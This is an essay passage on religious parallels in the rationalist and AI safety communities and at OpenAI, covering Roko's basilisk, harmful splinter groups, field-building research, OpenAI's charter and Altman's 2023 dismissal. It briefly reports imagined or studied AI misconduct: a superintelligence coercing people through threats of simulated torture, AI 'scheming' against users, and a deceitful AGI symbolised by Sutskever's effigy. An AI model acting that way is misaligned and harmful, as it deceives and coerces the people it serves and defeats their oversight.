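3. Suppose they predict that it will punish anyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Some will then help out of fear.
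4. The superintelligence therefore has a reason to be the kind of machine that carries out the punishment.

The threat applies only to people who have thought about the argument, so on this reasoning, reading it is dangerous. People therefore named it after the basilisk, a mythical beast that kills anyone who looks at it.

Once the machine exists, punishing people won't make it exist any sooner, so Roko's argument relied on an unusual kind of decision theory, in which it can be rational to carry out a threat because others would have predicted it. Yudkowsky had been developing a theory of that general kind. Even under such a theory, people can adopt a policy of ignoring these threats, which makes it pointless to threaten them.

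Yudkowsky angrily rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. His reaction made the idea famous. He later explained that he had not thought the argument worked, but he had been shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would publish it, and had worried that some other version might work.

As an idea, the basilisk resembles the Christian hell. It also includes a judgement of people by whether they helped bring about the kingdom, which Geraci's three features leave out. But one member proposed it, the founder suppressed it and nobody taught it as doctrine. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers, most respondents rejected the argument, though a minority said it had at some time made them anxious. So the episode is weak evidence of what members in general believed. It is better evidence about authority, since one man could ban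 a topic from the community's main forum for years, although members could and did discuss it elsewhere.

### The testimony of 2021

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation that studied psychology and hoped to use it to improve the world on a grand scale. She described long sessions in which colleagues examined one another's minds, a shared belief that the group's work was enormously important, and psychological harm that lasted after she left.

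Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, replied within days with a LessWrong essay arguing that her experiences around MIRI and CFAR resembled Curzi's in several ways. Colleagues kept research secret in case it hastened a catastrophe. Many of them thought that AGI was near and that the outcome might depend on a handful of people, themselves included. Taylor had a psychotic episode in 2017, which she connected to this atmosphere, and she knew of other breakdowns in the wider community.

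Her essay drew hundreds of comments. Some people who had worked at the two organisations said her description did not match their experience and thought the comparison with Leverage unfair. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the best-known rationalist blogger, put much of the blame on one social circle at the edge of the community. Taylor disputed this, and Alexander later qualified what he had written.

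These accounts are first-hand and detailed, but there are few of them. People who suffered have more reason to write than people who were content, but those who still depend on the group for work or friends have a reason to keep quiet, and nobody knows how far these effects cancel out. No one has compared the group's rate of breakdowns with the rate among other young adults in demanding jobs far from home. The argument took place publicly and at great length on the community's own forum, which a group with tight control over its members would probably not allow.

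### Why some groups went wrong

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025) is the fullest attempt to explain the damage. Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the community, wanted to explain why a movement devoted to clear thinking had produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, while most of its members led ordinary lives. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to such groups, chiefly Leverage, the Zizians (a group linked to six violent deaths) and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader, Brent Dill, faces allegations of rape. The interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. They were probably franker with Brennan than they would have been with an outsider, but Brennan also risked offending more friends than an outsider would have.

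Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs came first, whereas researchers who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as a cover for a leader's control. The Zizians had spent years arguing for a version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened, and Brennan thinks that they acted on it. At Leverage, no single person was to blame. Researchers there diagrammed one another's minds according to a theory of how goals and beliefs connect. They later came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually, even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around someone's belief in the occult.

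Brennan connects such beliefs to rationalists' admiration for taking ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever a belief implies, and for agency, the willingness to do unusual things in pursuit of a goal. A person with both traits will do more good than most if the idea is right and more harm if it is wrong. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists who distrust mainstream experts may end up handing their thinking to someone else, "but not to the typical authorities".

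Belief that AGI might soon wipe out humanity made it hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist. But many of the people drawn to the Sequences lacked the skills or health to work on AI, and they attached themselves to any project that might let them help. Others spent hours trying to repair their own minds so that they could be useful. One interviewee described the Zizians' story as one "in which they matter". Concern about AGI in these groups was close to what Tillich meant by religion, a concern that orders everything else, and it harmed people.

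The same belief helped other people. Mike Blume was as sincere and as vulnerable as many of those who came to harm. He was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed in the mornings because he thought the whole future depended on it. He learned to program and recovered, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

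Brennan thinks the difference came from how members spent their days. People from Benton House remembered learning to drive, getting a first job and scrambling thirty eggs in a wok, while people from the damaged groups remembered ten-hour conversations about what it meant that someone had eaten the last chip. Within Leverage, teams with a practical project, such as launching a cryptocurrency, fared better than those whose members worked on one another's minds. Isolation made things worse. Leverage's researchers lived together and dated one another, and the organisation handled their meals and even their post. Its research groups also kept secrets from each other, so the healthier groups could not act as a check on the rest.

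Brennan therefore advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the movement, test their beliefs against something external, and distrust any long chain of reasoning that ends in permission to hurt someone. Brennan also says the community should stop treating people as failures for not having a job in AI safety. This advice, which was prompted by real casualties, is much more specific than Yudkowsky's advice of 2007.

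Ten interviews cannot show that rationalists form abusive groups more often than other people. One interviewee suspected that they don't, and that a murder with an elaborate philosophical justification gets more attention. Nobody has counted the group houses that had no serious problems. The comparison between groups is more convincing. Benton House and the healthier teams at Leverage shared most of their beliefs with the groups that failed, so a belief in approaching catastrophe can't have been enough by itself to make a group fail.

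### Ahmed and colleagues on how the field reproduces itself

By the early 2020s the community had grown well beyond its group houses. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, had met its members for years as a graduate student at Berkeley and thought of them as tightly knit but marginal. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, began giving large sums to their causes through a foundation called the Future Fund. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to know what effect the money would have, and in 2024 they published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal *First Monday*.

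The researchers borrowed two ideas from the sociology of science. An epistemic community is a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and an epistemic culture is the set of habits it uses to decide what counts as knowledge. Ahmed explains in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they started with the Future Fund and looked at who was doing AI safety work. They then analysed four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed also mentions interviews, but at least some belong to a separate study of what people mean when they say they work on "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.

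One article on the AI safety community concluded that effective altruists, people worried about human extinction and AI safety researchers had merged into a single community, and that its forums, forecasts, papers and prizes supported one another. Members use the forums to recruit people and publish their work, and the forecasts to judge how urgent that work is. They build on one another's papers, often without peer review, and the prizes pay outsiders to work on the same questions. As members move into companies, universities and government, they take the community's assumptions with them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, cites the article in warning about "monoculture", because members rely heavily on trust and reputation when they judge one another's claims.

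For one of its contests, the Future Fund published its own probabilities: 20 per cent that AGI would arrive by 2043, 60 per cent that it would arrive by 2100, and 15 per cent that, if it came by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or suffer some comparable disaster. The fund offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved one of these numbers far enough, which for the risk of disaster meant down to 7 per cent or up to 35. Entrants could publish anywhere, but the fund suggested LessWrong and two related forums.

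The contest counts against the charge that these people ignored evidence, since a religious body would not normally pay half a million dollars to anyone who could halve its belief in the apocalypse. But as Ahmed's analysis shows, it did not settle the matter. Entrants had to argue in probabilities about AGI, so a critic who thought "AGI" too vague to have a probability could hardly enter.

The article also has limits. Ahmed and her colleagues chose to study one community in depth rather than compare it with another, so they cannot say which of its habits are unusual. Published documents show what a community rewards, but not how firmly its members hold their beliefs. The article appeared in a special issue on power in AI, and one of its editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had done the peer review "with each other". Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers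 of some of the papers had found them too negative or too general about people. He took this as pressure not to criticise the field. He may be right, or the reviewers' objections may have been fair.

### From a belief to a career

The article opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, browses the forums and decides to spend her career on risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and one day notices that a single community has influenced most of the big decisions of her adult life.

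An institution supports each step. 80,000 Hours, a career service, ranks problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone will score it very high on importance, and when few people worked on it, it also scored high on neglect. The service's job board includes openings at OpenAI and Anthropic. A training programme called MATS matches beginners with mentors, and Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, until it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. To post on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Much of the funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main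 funder. The last step may be a job at Anthropic, which Ahmed estimates pays $400,000 a year.

Once someone's salary, friends and perhaps partner all come from the same few AI safety organisations, she would lose a lot by deciding that the risk is small. This gives her a reason to keep believing in the risk whether or not it is real. Oncologists also earn their living from a belief about what kills people, but they can check that belief against what happens to their patients. Nobody can yet count deaths from a superintelligence, so people in AI safety rely more on their colleagues' opinions.

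Recruitment can also lead to more recruitment. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, describes what it calls the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has multiplied their own impact. The post points out that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research.

But people can enter by these routes without believing very much. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to get a term free of teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She has also kept meeting people in effective altruist T-shirts who say they like the community but don't agree with all the ideas, as some churchgoers do. The size of the field is therefore a poor measure of how many people are convinced, since some members care more about the community than the ideas.

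### An ordinary young field?

A defender can accept nearly all of this and reply that every new research field grows in the same way. Its founders write books that excite students, find a sympathetic donor, start their own meetings and hire people they know. Artificial intelligence itself began like this. In the podcast, Ahmed cites a history of data by Chris Wiggins and Matt Jones, who describe how the mathematician John McCarthy coined the name when he was seeking money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Transformer adds that academics marry one another so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs in one town has a name, the "two-body problem". Safety researchers also had little choice but to build their own institutions when universities regarded them as cranks.

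Ahmed accepts much of this. On Overthink, she said the community has not distorted the think tanks, polling organisations and philanthropies it uses, because it uses them as they were designed to be used. She objects to how much influence a small group has gained this way. She told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists sympathetic to the cause pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential figures in AI come from AI safety. Her complaint is about lobbying, and whether it is justified doesn't depend on which cause is being promoted.

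The field may be unusual in how much its members' lives overlap. Transformer describes researchers, funders and company staff who work in the same few buildings and sometimes live with, date and talk online only to one another. This is a milder form of the isolation Brennan warned about. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field. Asked what mistakes the community had made, some named insularity and too little contact with academia.

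A science can also go wrong in this way without being religious. Transformer quotes researchers who compare current studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. Those earlier scientists were sincere and close-knit, and they saw more in their chimpanzees' signing than was there. The researchers quoted think scheming is a real risk and want better experiments.

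The field has since moved some way into mainstream science. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97 per cent of them at mainstream venues for machine learning and language processing. Nearly three-quarters deal with how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. Hardly any are about the catastrophes that researchers cite when they explain the field to the public. Outside reviewers therefore now check much of the engineering, but the arguments that persuaded many of the engineers to join the field are still examined mostly on the forums.

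## 2013 to 2023: OpenAI and the mission to build AGI

In 2013, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman was a partner at Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. That year he shared a saying he had heard from the software executive Qi Lu in a short blog post, *Successful people*. The saying begins "Successful people create companies. More successful people create countries" and ends "The most successful people create religions."

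Altman did not know who had said it first. He added that "the most successful founders do not set out to create companies". They want to build something "closer to a religion", he wrote, and eventually find that founding a company is the easiest way to do it. He thought this was most of the reason big companies seldom come from pivots, in which a start-up drops its first idea for a more promising one.

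People often misquote Altman's 2013 post. Calfkicker's *Before OpenAI, Sam Altman Argued the Most Powerful Companies Function Like Religions* says he concluded that the best way to build a religion is to build a company, which turns his description of what successful founders do into a recommendation. The same article reports that the journalist Karen Hao thinks Altman deliberately applied the idea when he founded OpenAI. The post alone can't establish that. It doesn't mention AI, and by "religion" Altman seems to have meant a purpose that people would work for before there was any product to sell, which is fairly ordinary advice in Silicon Valley. But it shows that he had thought about what a shared mission can do for a company two years before he needed to recruit people to OpenAI.

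### A church of AI

The engineer Anthony Levandowski, who had made a fortune developing self-driving cars at Google, founded an actual religion, Way of the Future, which he set up in 2015 as a nonprofit religious corporation. Solon (2017) reported in the *Guardian* that state filings uncovered by *Wired* gave its mission as "to develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* (Epstein) reports that Levandowski also applied to the US tax authorities to register it as a church and told them that its members would worship this Godhead.

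The church became famous through Harris's *Wired* interview, *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Levandowski said that AI would "effectively be a god", meaning that it would be vastly more intelligent than any person, though he did not expect this "next week or next year". According to Futurism, he planned a gospel called "The Manual", public ceremonies and probably a building. He advised people to get on good terms with the machine before it took over. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked, in a passage that Afflictor reprints. He reasoned that people feed their pets and take them to the vet, but are less kind to an animal that bites. Roko's basilisk rests on a similar idea but imagines a much crueler machine.

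Way of the Future fits Tylor's definition of religion better than anything at OpenAI does, but there is little evidence that it had a congregation. Its timing also made people suspicious. Google's self-driving car business had accused Levandowski of taking 14,000 confidential files and was suing Uber, his new employer, over them. On 16 May 2017 Uber threatened to fire him unless he cooperated with the case. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he drafted the church's bylaws the next day, making himself its leader until he resigned or died. However, he had founded the church two years before the lawsuit.

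Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret and received a presidential pardon in January 2021. He dissolved the church at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP's legal defence fund, a civil rights charity. He revived the church in November 2023. DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023) reports that he told Bloomberg he used the word "church" because he believed AI would meet many of the expectations people bring to religion. According to Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, he said "a couple thousand people" were taking part, but there appears to be no independent count.

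### Recruiting people who already believed

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit, in December 2015. Its first statement of purpose was modest. In a tax filing for 2016, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to do so "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It expected AI to "help shape the 21st century".

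Altman was bolder in private. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If not, he thought someone other than Google should develop it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

Most AI researchers at the time avoided the term AGI, and many thought people who used it were cranks. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that when OpenAI announced its aim, an eminent scientist at another laboratory messaged reporters to say that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI. The story flatters OpenAI, but researchers really were sceptical, and *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) described a field still debating whether AGI was possible.

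Scorn for AGI helped OpenAI recruit, because researchers who took the idea seriously had few places to work on it openly. The main alternative, DeepMind, belonged to Google. Sutskever later recalled that the pitch to recruits was "You're going to save the world". Google offered him $6 million a year to turn OpenAI down. OpenAI could not match this, but Altman emailed Musk that Google's people "unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on their side". Sutskever joined anyway, as did other programmers who took large pay cuts. Accepting less money is good evidence of commitment, though OpenAI still paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filings.

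Hiring like this produces a selection effect. If a laboratory attracts people who already expect AGI and puts off those who think it absurd, its staff will be full of believers even if nobody changes their mind after joining. This makes it harder to test Hao's later claim that insiders' conviction grows with time.

### The charter

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) responded by describing AGI as either the Holy Grail or Pandora's box, depending on whom you ask. OpenAI had wanted to help the world build safe AI two years earlier, but in the charter it promised to try to build AGI itself. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and argued that it could only influence AI by being at the cutting edge. It also conceded that the timeline to AGI was uncertain.

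OpenAI also made an unusual promise. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety work and later co-founded Anthropic, had pushed for this clause. It makes sense only for people who think that AGI is coming and that a race to build it could be disastrous, since a company that only wanted to sell software would have no reason to promise to help a competitor.

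OpenAI kept wide discretion over its promise to assist a rival, however, because its own leaders would judge whether the rival was close enough to AGI and safe enough to help. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever announced a new company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn a limited profit. In *The OpenAI Mission*, they explained that OpenAI needed to raise more capital to pursue its mission. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Amodei had asked Altman to protect the promise to assist a rival above everything else in the deal. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember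 this.

In April 2026 Altman published five new principles for OpenAI. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counts two mentions of AGI in them, compared with twelve in the charter, and notes that they omit the charter's promise to stop competing. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website that summer. OpenAI never had to keep that promise, its most demanding one, and by the time Altman left it out, several other companies were building models about as good as OpenAI's.

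### Three days in the office

Hao was among the first journalists OpenAI allowed to make a long visit. She spent three days at its San Francisco office in 2019 and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. Her profile, published in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020, is the source of much later talk about OpenAI's religious atmosphere. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) repeats its most quoted details, that Brockman recited the charter "like scripture" and that the document was so "sacred" that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to it. Inverse also got the impression that the charter was a sacred text.

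The religious language is Hao's. She also reported Brockman's more ordinary explanation, that he knew the lines because he had spent so long getting them exactly right. The link to pay is better evidence because it comes from an internal document. OpenAI's scale of technical grades required junior staff to understand and internalise the charter, more senior staff to keep their teams' projects consistent with it, and those near the top to hold colleagues to it. A church might assess its clergy in much the same way, but many companies also assess people against official values, and OpenAI was unusual mainly in the content of its values. Amazon, for example, is well known for judging job candidates by its "leadership principles".

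Every year OpenAI's staff voted on when AGI would arrive. Hao reported that half of them expected it within 15 years, that their estimates differed widely, and that they mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond. People who want to enforce a doctrine don't usually hold a yearly vote on it and treat their disagreement lightly. The vote also shows that the staff took AGI seriously early, since few laboratories in 2019 would have considered the question worth asking.

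Hao's main complaint was that OpenAI did not live up to its public statements. It had promised openness, but she found it preoccupied with secrecy, its image and its employees' loyalty. Many people would speak to her only anonymously, some because they feared retaliation. Barker would find such fear more telling than any number of recitations because it concerns power over members, though it is also common at companies with valuable secrets.

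### The chant, the effigy and the bunker

When writers compare OpenAI to a religious movement, the three scenes they cite most often all come from Hao's reporting. Each centres on Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, based on conversations with ten current and former employees, that Ilya Sutskever led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party. Employees liked the phrase enough to make an emoji of it for their internal chat, and OpenAI later put it on plaques, brochures and merchandise. Sutskever had used it to warn colleagues about the risks of what they were building, but after 2023 it became a cheerful slogan about abundance. Jan Leike, who led safety research with Sutskever, still meant it as a warning when he resigned in 2024 and urged his former colleagues to "learn to feel the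 AGI" and act with suitable gravity.

A chant at an office party is poor evidence of religious feeling. Walmart employees have had a company cheer for decades, and people don't generally take it as a sign of worship. Leike's message is better evidence because he wrote it in earnest, when he had nothing to gain from pleasing his employer.

The second scene comes from the same article, which cites two people familiar with the event. Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy from a local artist for a retreat of OpenAI's leaders and set it on fire. It represented an "unaligned" AI, one that does not do what people want. Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) adds that he presented it as an AGI that OpenAI had thought was good but then found to be deceitful, and told the company's leaders it was their duty to destroy it.

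This was plainly a ritual, but it was also theatre. It took place in northern California, where the Burning Man festival, at which a crowd burns a huge wooden figure, has long been popular with people in technology. The lesson was that developers should get rid of a model that turns out to be lying, however much money they have spent on it, which would fit in a safety briefing. Sutskever's colleagues already knew his taste for ceremony. In 2019 he had conducted Brockman's wedding at the OpenAI office, with a robotic hand as the ring bearer. People at such an event can be both amused and moved, and neither of the two sources could report what everyone round the fire believed.

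In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was talking to a group of new researchers about the future when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", according to Fortune (2025), which drew on an extract from Hao's book in *The Atlantic*. A researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, and that going in would be optional. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises the extract, reports that the researcher told Hao this and that two other sources confirmed Sutskever often mentioned a bunker. The extract drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Sutskever declined to comment.

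The same researcher said that some people at OpenAI, including Sutskever, believed AGI would bring about a rapture: "Literally, a rapture." This is one colleague's account of what other people believed, and "the rapture of the nerds" had been a stock joke about such beliefs for twenty-five years. Believers would not need a bunker in the Christian rapture, because Christ lifts them into heaven. A bunker does have a practical use for people who expect to own the most valuable machine in history, since they might well worry about spies and armies. When Altman was planning OpenAI in 2015, he thought the government might one day have to nationalise it and move its work to a secure site in the desert.

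Sutskever was probably not just joking, even though "optional" sounds like a joke, because two sources confirmed the account. He may have believed in the danger and still been joking about the bunker itself. If so, the story is good evidence of his own conviction but only weak evidence that others shared it. No report shows that OpenAI took any steps to build a bunker.

### The board against the staff

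OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. He was in Las Vegas when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read out a short statement. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

Many people immediately took Altman's dismissal to be a dispute over doctrine. Fortune (2023) cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that AI safety was central to the dispute, and noted that Sutskever thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* described Altman's opponents as the conservative wing of a faith with "many popes". Altman's advisers had their own reasons to encourage this interpretation. Chris Lehane, who was managing his public relations, called the dismissal a coup by effective altruists.

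Documents that have come out since then point to a more mundane explanation. Sutskever had sent other board members about seventy pages of messages and notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found in the memos of Sutskever and Amodei "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever's list of Altman's habits began with "Lying". Any company's board might dismiss a chief executive for that. Sutskever's beliefs about AGI made it more urgent. He told another board member that he didn't think Altman "should have his finger on the button", a phrase that makes sense only if AGI is coming soon.

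Brockman resigned the same day. In the podcast episode *Greg Brockman*, he describes going to Altman's house the next morning to design a replacement company, which they called Phoenix. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By the middle of the next week, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They called the board "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and complained that, when warned the company might collapse, the board had answered that destroying it "would be consistent with the mission".

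That answer follows from the charter. If OpenAI exists to make AGI benefit humanity, and the directors decide that it is doing the opposite, they should let it collapse. The outside directors also held no shares in OpenAI, so they could say this without putting their own money at risk.

Many employees stood to make millions of dollars from an upcoming share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive suspended the deal within hours of Altman's dismissal and signaled that it would go ahead only if he returned. Signing the letter therefore served employees' financial interests. Some who hesitated also received calls from colleagues pleading with them to sign. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman didn't return.

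The letter doesn't show whether the staff chose money over the mission, as critics claim, because both money and belief in AGI were reasons to sign it. An employee who cared only about AGI could have reasoned that Altman was the person most likely to build it, or that the team mattered more than which company employed it. Moving to Microsoft would have meant carrying on with the same work. The signatories did give up the principle that a nonprofit board should be able to stop the company, and those who had taken the charter literally ought to have found that hard. A choice that cost them their shares, as some later resignations did, would have been a better test of their motives.

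Altman was back in less than five days. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their seats on the board, and the share sale went ahead. Employees call the episode "the Blip", after the Marvel films in which half of humanity vanishes and then returns. In a blog post, Altman (2026) wrote that he was not proud of how he had handled the conflict. He blamed some of the drama among AI companies on a "ring of power" effect, in which the idea of being the one to control AGI "makes people do crazy things".

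### Belief or a sales pitch?

A simpler explanation for the talk of AGI is that it brings in staff and money. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI had no business model before its first popular products. Altman told an audience in 2019 that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn a return for investors. When people laughed, he said, "It is what I actually believe is gonna happen."

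For an investor, AGI is more attractive than an ordinary product because its possible value has no upper limit. Altman said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is everything that events here and now could ever affect, so he was offering a share of almost everything. Anyone who gives this even a tiny chance can justify a very large investment, by an argument similar to Pascal's for betting on God.

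Some of the evidence shows OpenAI's leaders adjusting their story about AGI to the listener. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked how he knew, he said, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim found no sign of the project and concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman does not recall putting the claim quite that way. He used the same atomic bomb comparison to argue for caution when speaking to people worried about safety.

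Talk of danger also helped OpenAI keep its staff. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, later called the announcement "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said the team got between one and two per cent. OpenAI disputes this.

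If AGI was mainly a slogan for raising money, one would expect Altman to lose interest in it once OpenAI had customers, and to some extent he did. The Enlightened Spectator, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that Altman put AGI at the centre of OpenAI's mission in 2015, called it "a very sloppy term" ten years later, and then "not a super-useful term". But he still makes the forecast in other words, writing in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, argues that Altman turns to hype whenever he is in trouble. Testing this would take a dated list of his troubles and his announcements, including those he made when things were going well.

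The sales explanation accounts well for what OpenAI told investors and officials, but not for some of what its people did. Talking about AGI in 2015 risked putting off most of the researchers OpenAI might have hired. Sutskever turned down millions of dollars from Google. In 2023 he moved against Altman while a share sale was pending, even though he had a stake in OpenAI himself. People can also sincerely believe a claim they profit from, as many chemists at drug companies believe that their medicines work.

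Altman's sincerity is the hardest to judge. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said he had believed since before OpenAI that building AGI and making it a force for good would be one of the most "impactful, positive things anybody could ever do". His 2015 emails to Musk express the same belief in private, but they were also a pitch to a man who feared AI and had a billion dollars to pledge. Hao had unusual access to OpenAI, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* notes, but even she is unsure whether Altman is a believer or a strategist who knows how to talk to believers. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people who had dealt with him and could not tell either. Sue Yoon, a former board member, suggested to them that he could be both a salesman and a believer. She thought he was no schemer and convinced himself of each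 new version of his sales pitch because he was "too caught up in his own self-belief".

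## From 2023: the claim that rival AI camps share one secular religion

In 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres began to argue that people who fear AI and people who want to build it faster share one worldview, which Torres calls a secular religion. Months later, much of the press treated Altman's dismissal as a clash between these two camps. Gebru founded the research institute DAIR and is known for her work on how AI systems discriminate. Torres studies ideas about human extinction.

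Gebru and Torres call this worldview TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements. In late 2022, Gebru suggested that they write a paper on how eugenics, the project of improving humanity through selective breeding, had influenced the pursuit of AGI. While drafting it, they repeatedly had to explain that someone had belonged to five movements with long names, so Torres coined an acronym. Torres explained it to general readers in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The paper was published in April 2024, in the same issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's article on AI safety.

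### The seven movements

Torres puts the movements roughly in order of appearance:

- Transhumanists want technology to turn people into "posthumans", who might even have new senses such as echolocation. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957.
- Extropianism, Max More's libertarian circle, was the first organised transhumanist movement. Hardly anyone uses the name today.
- Singularitarians, of whom Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky were the best known, want to help bring the singularity about.
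- Cosmists expect people to merge with machines, spread through space and eventually re-engineer space and time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, set out the modern version in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010).
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong.
- Effective altruism began with global poverty and later took up risks from AI.
- Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, holds that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time.

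Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism its "galaxy brain", because longtermism combines the main themes of the other movements into one view of what the future can and should be. Longtermists often base their arguments on how many people could live in that future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that it could contain at least 10⁵⁸ people living in computer simulations. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion would save 10⁴⁰ lives on average, far more than the eight billion now on Earth. Torres fears that someone who accepts this calculation could justify almost any harm to people alive today.

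### The case for a single bundle

The movements share people. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the extropians' discussions, helped to found longtermism and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky went from the extropians to founding the rationalists, and once hired Goertzel. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind. The company got its first money from the investor Peter Thiel, through a conference that Thiel, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil had set up. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

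The rival camps also share funders. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from AI. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency billionaire, pays for much of the institute's work. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list for the paper, includes a report on a single $665 million gift to the institute. Anthropic began with money from backers connected to effective altruism.

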